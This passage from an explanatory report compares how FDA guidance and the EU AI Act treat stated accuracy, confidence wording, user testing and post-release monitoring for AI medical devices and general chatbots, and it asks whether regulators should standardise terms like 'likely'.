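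Software that analyses scans for diagnosis doesn't qualify for the exemption. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Their manufacturers must, among other duties, maintain quality management and report adverse events. These reports can reveal an injury that someone connects with the device, but they are less likely to reveal that diagnoses a system calls "likely" are correct 50% of the time instead of 70%. Detecting that would require counting outcomes, as audits of breast imaging categories do.

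After an update, an earlier count of how often "likely" was right may also no longer apply. Regulators can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance, so that the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change.

FDA's more specific advice on AI-enabled devices is a draft from January 2025. In it, FDA encourages user-friendly labelling that explains what the AI does and its limits, and also covers validation and monitoring after release, according to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In October 2026, FDA made completing the draft a priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even the final version will contain only recommendations.

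### Language models and general chatbots

According to the Congressional Research Service, none of the authorised devices appears to use generative AI, which includes language models. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that do, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA says the paper is neither final nor draft guidance and changes no policy.

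One idea in the paper is to assess these devices somewhat as medicine assesses clinicians, by setting benchmarks and then confirming performance in clinical settings. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. This would make sense only if the monitoring could detect errors in stated confidence as well as obvious injuries. The agency received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied.

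FDA's guidance treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, even if it explains the basis for them. But device law covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and doesn't promote it for diagnosis can generally stay outside these rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. MedTech Dive reports that consumer AI tools are multiplying while no regulated device on the market uses generative AI.

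A patient can read a leaflet that the manufacturer had to test on readers, but then ask an untested chatbot what "common" means and get a figure far above the official range.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Under Article 13, developers will have to give the organisation that uses a system, such as a hospital, instructions that state its accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for particular groups and help users interpret the output. Article 14 will require developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override its output.

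Neither article requires a confidence level for each answer, specific wording, or a test of what readers understand. The accuracy figure in the instructions describes the system's performance over many cases, so it can hide very poor results on rare diseases. The instructions should warn of such results if the developer knows about them. Article 72 requires developers to monitor their systems after release.

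An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act as adopted in 2024 put diagnostic software in the second group if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it. A general chatbot usually falls outside both groups, because the classification depends largely on the purpose its developer intends.

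| Rule | Uncertainty stated for each answer | Set wording | Tests with users | Monitoring after release | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Not required, but recommends showing what is unknown about the patient | None | May be needed in some cases | Not covered | No |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Not required | Not required | Not required | Recommended | No |
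| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Not required, but developers must state the system's accuracy | None | Not required | Required by Article 72 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Should regulators fix the words?

Yang and colleagues say that a common structure for patient leaflets helps readers find information about different products and makes compliance easier to check. But a rigid template can preserve a design that works badly, as happened with the five European words for how often side effects occur. They recommend fixing the order of the main messages and the pass marks in tests, and letting companies adapt the rest if they have evidence that their changes work.

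The argument for standardisation also applies to clinical AI. A doctor who uses three systems would benefit if "likely" meant the same thing in all of them. But a shared definition wouldn't make the systems' answers more reliable, so someone would still have to check how often the diagnoses each system calls "likely" turn out to be correct.

Testing readers' understanding would also be harder. The naloxone label is a single text, so 710 people could read exactly what buyers would see. A language model writes a new reply for each patient, so a test could cover only a sample of replies or a fixed list of phrases. FDA's idea of assessing generative AI somewhat like a clinician could allow such a test, but benchmarks and clinical performance alone wouldn't show what readers take "likely" to mean.
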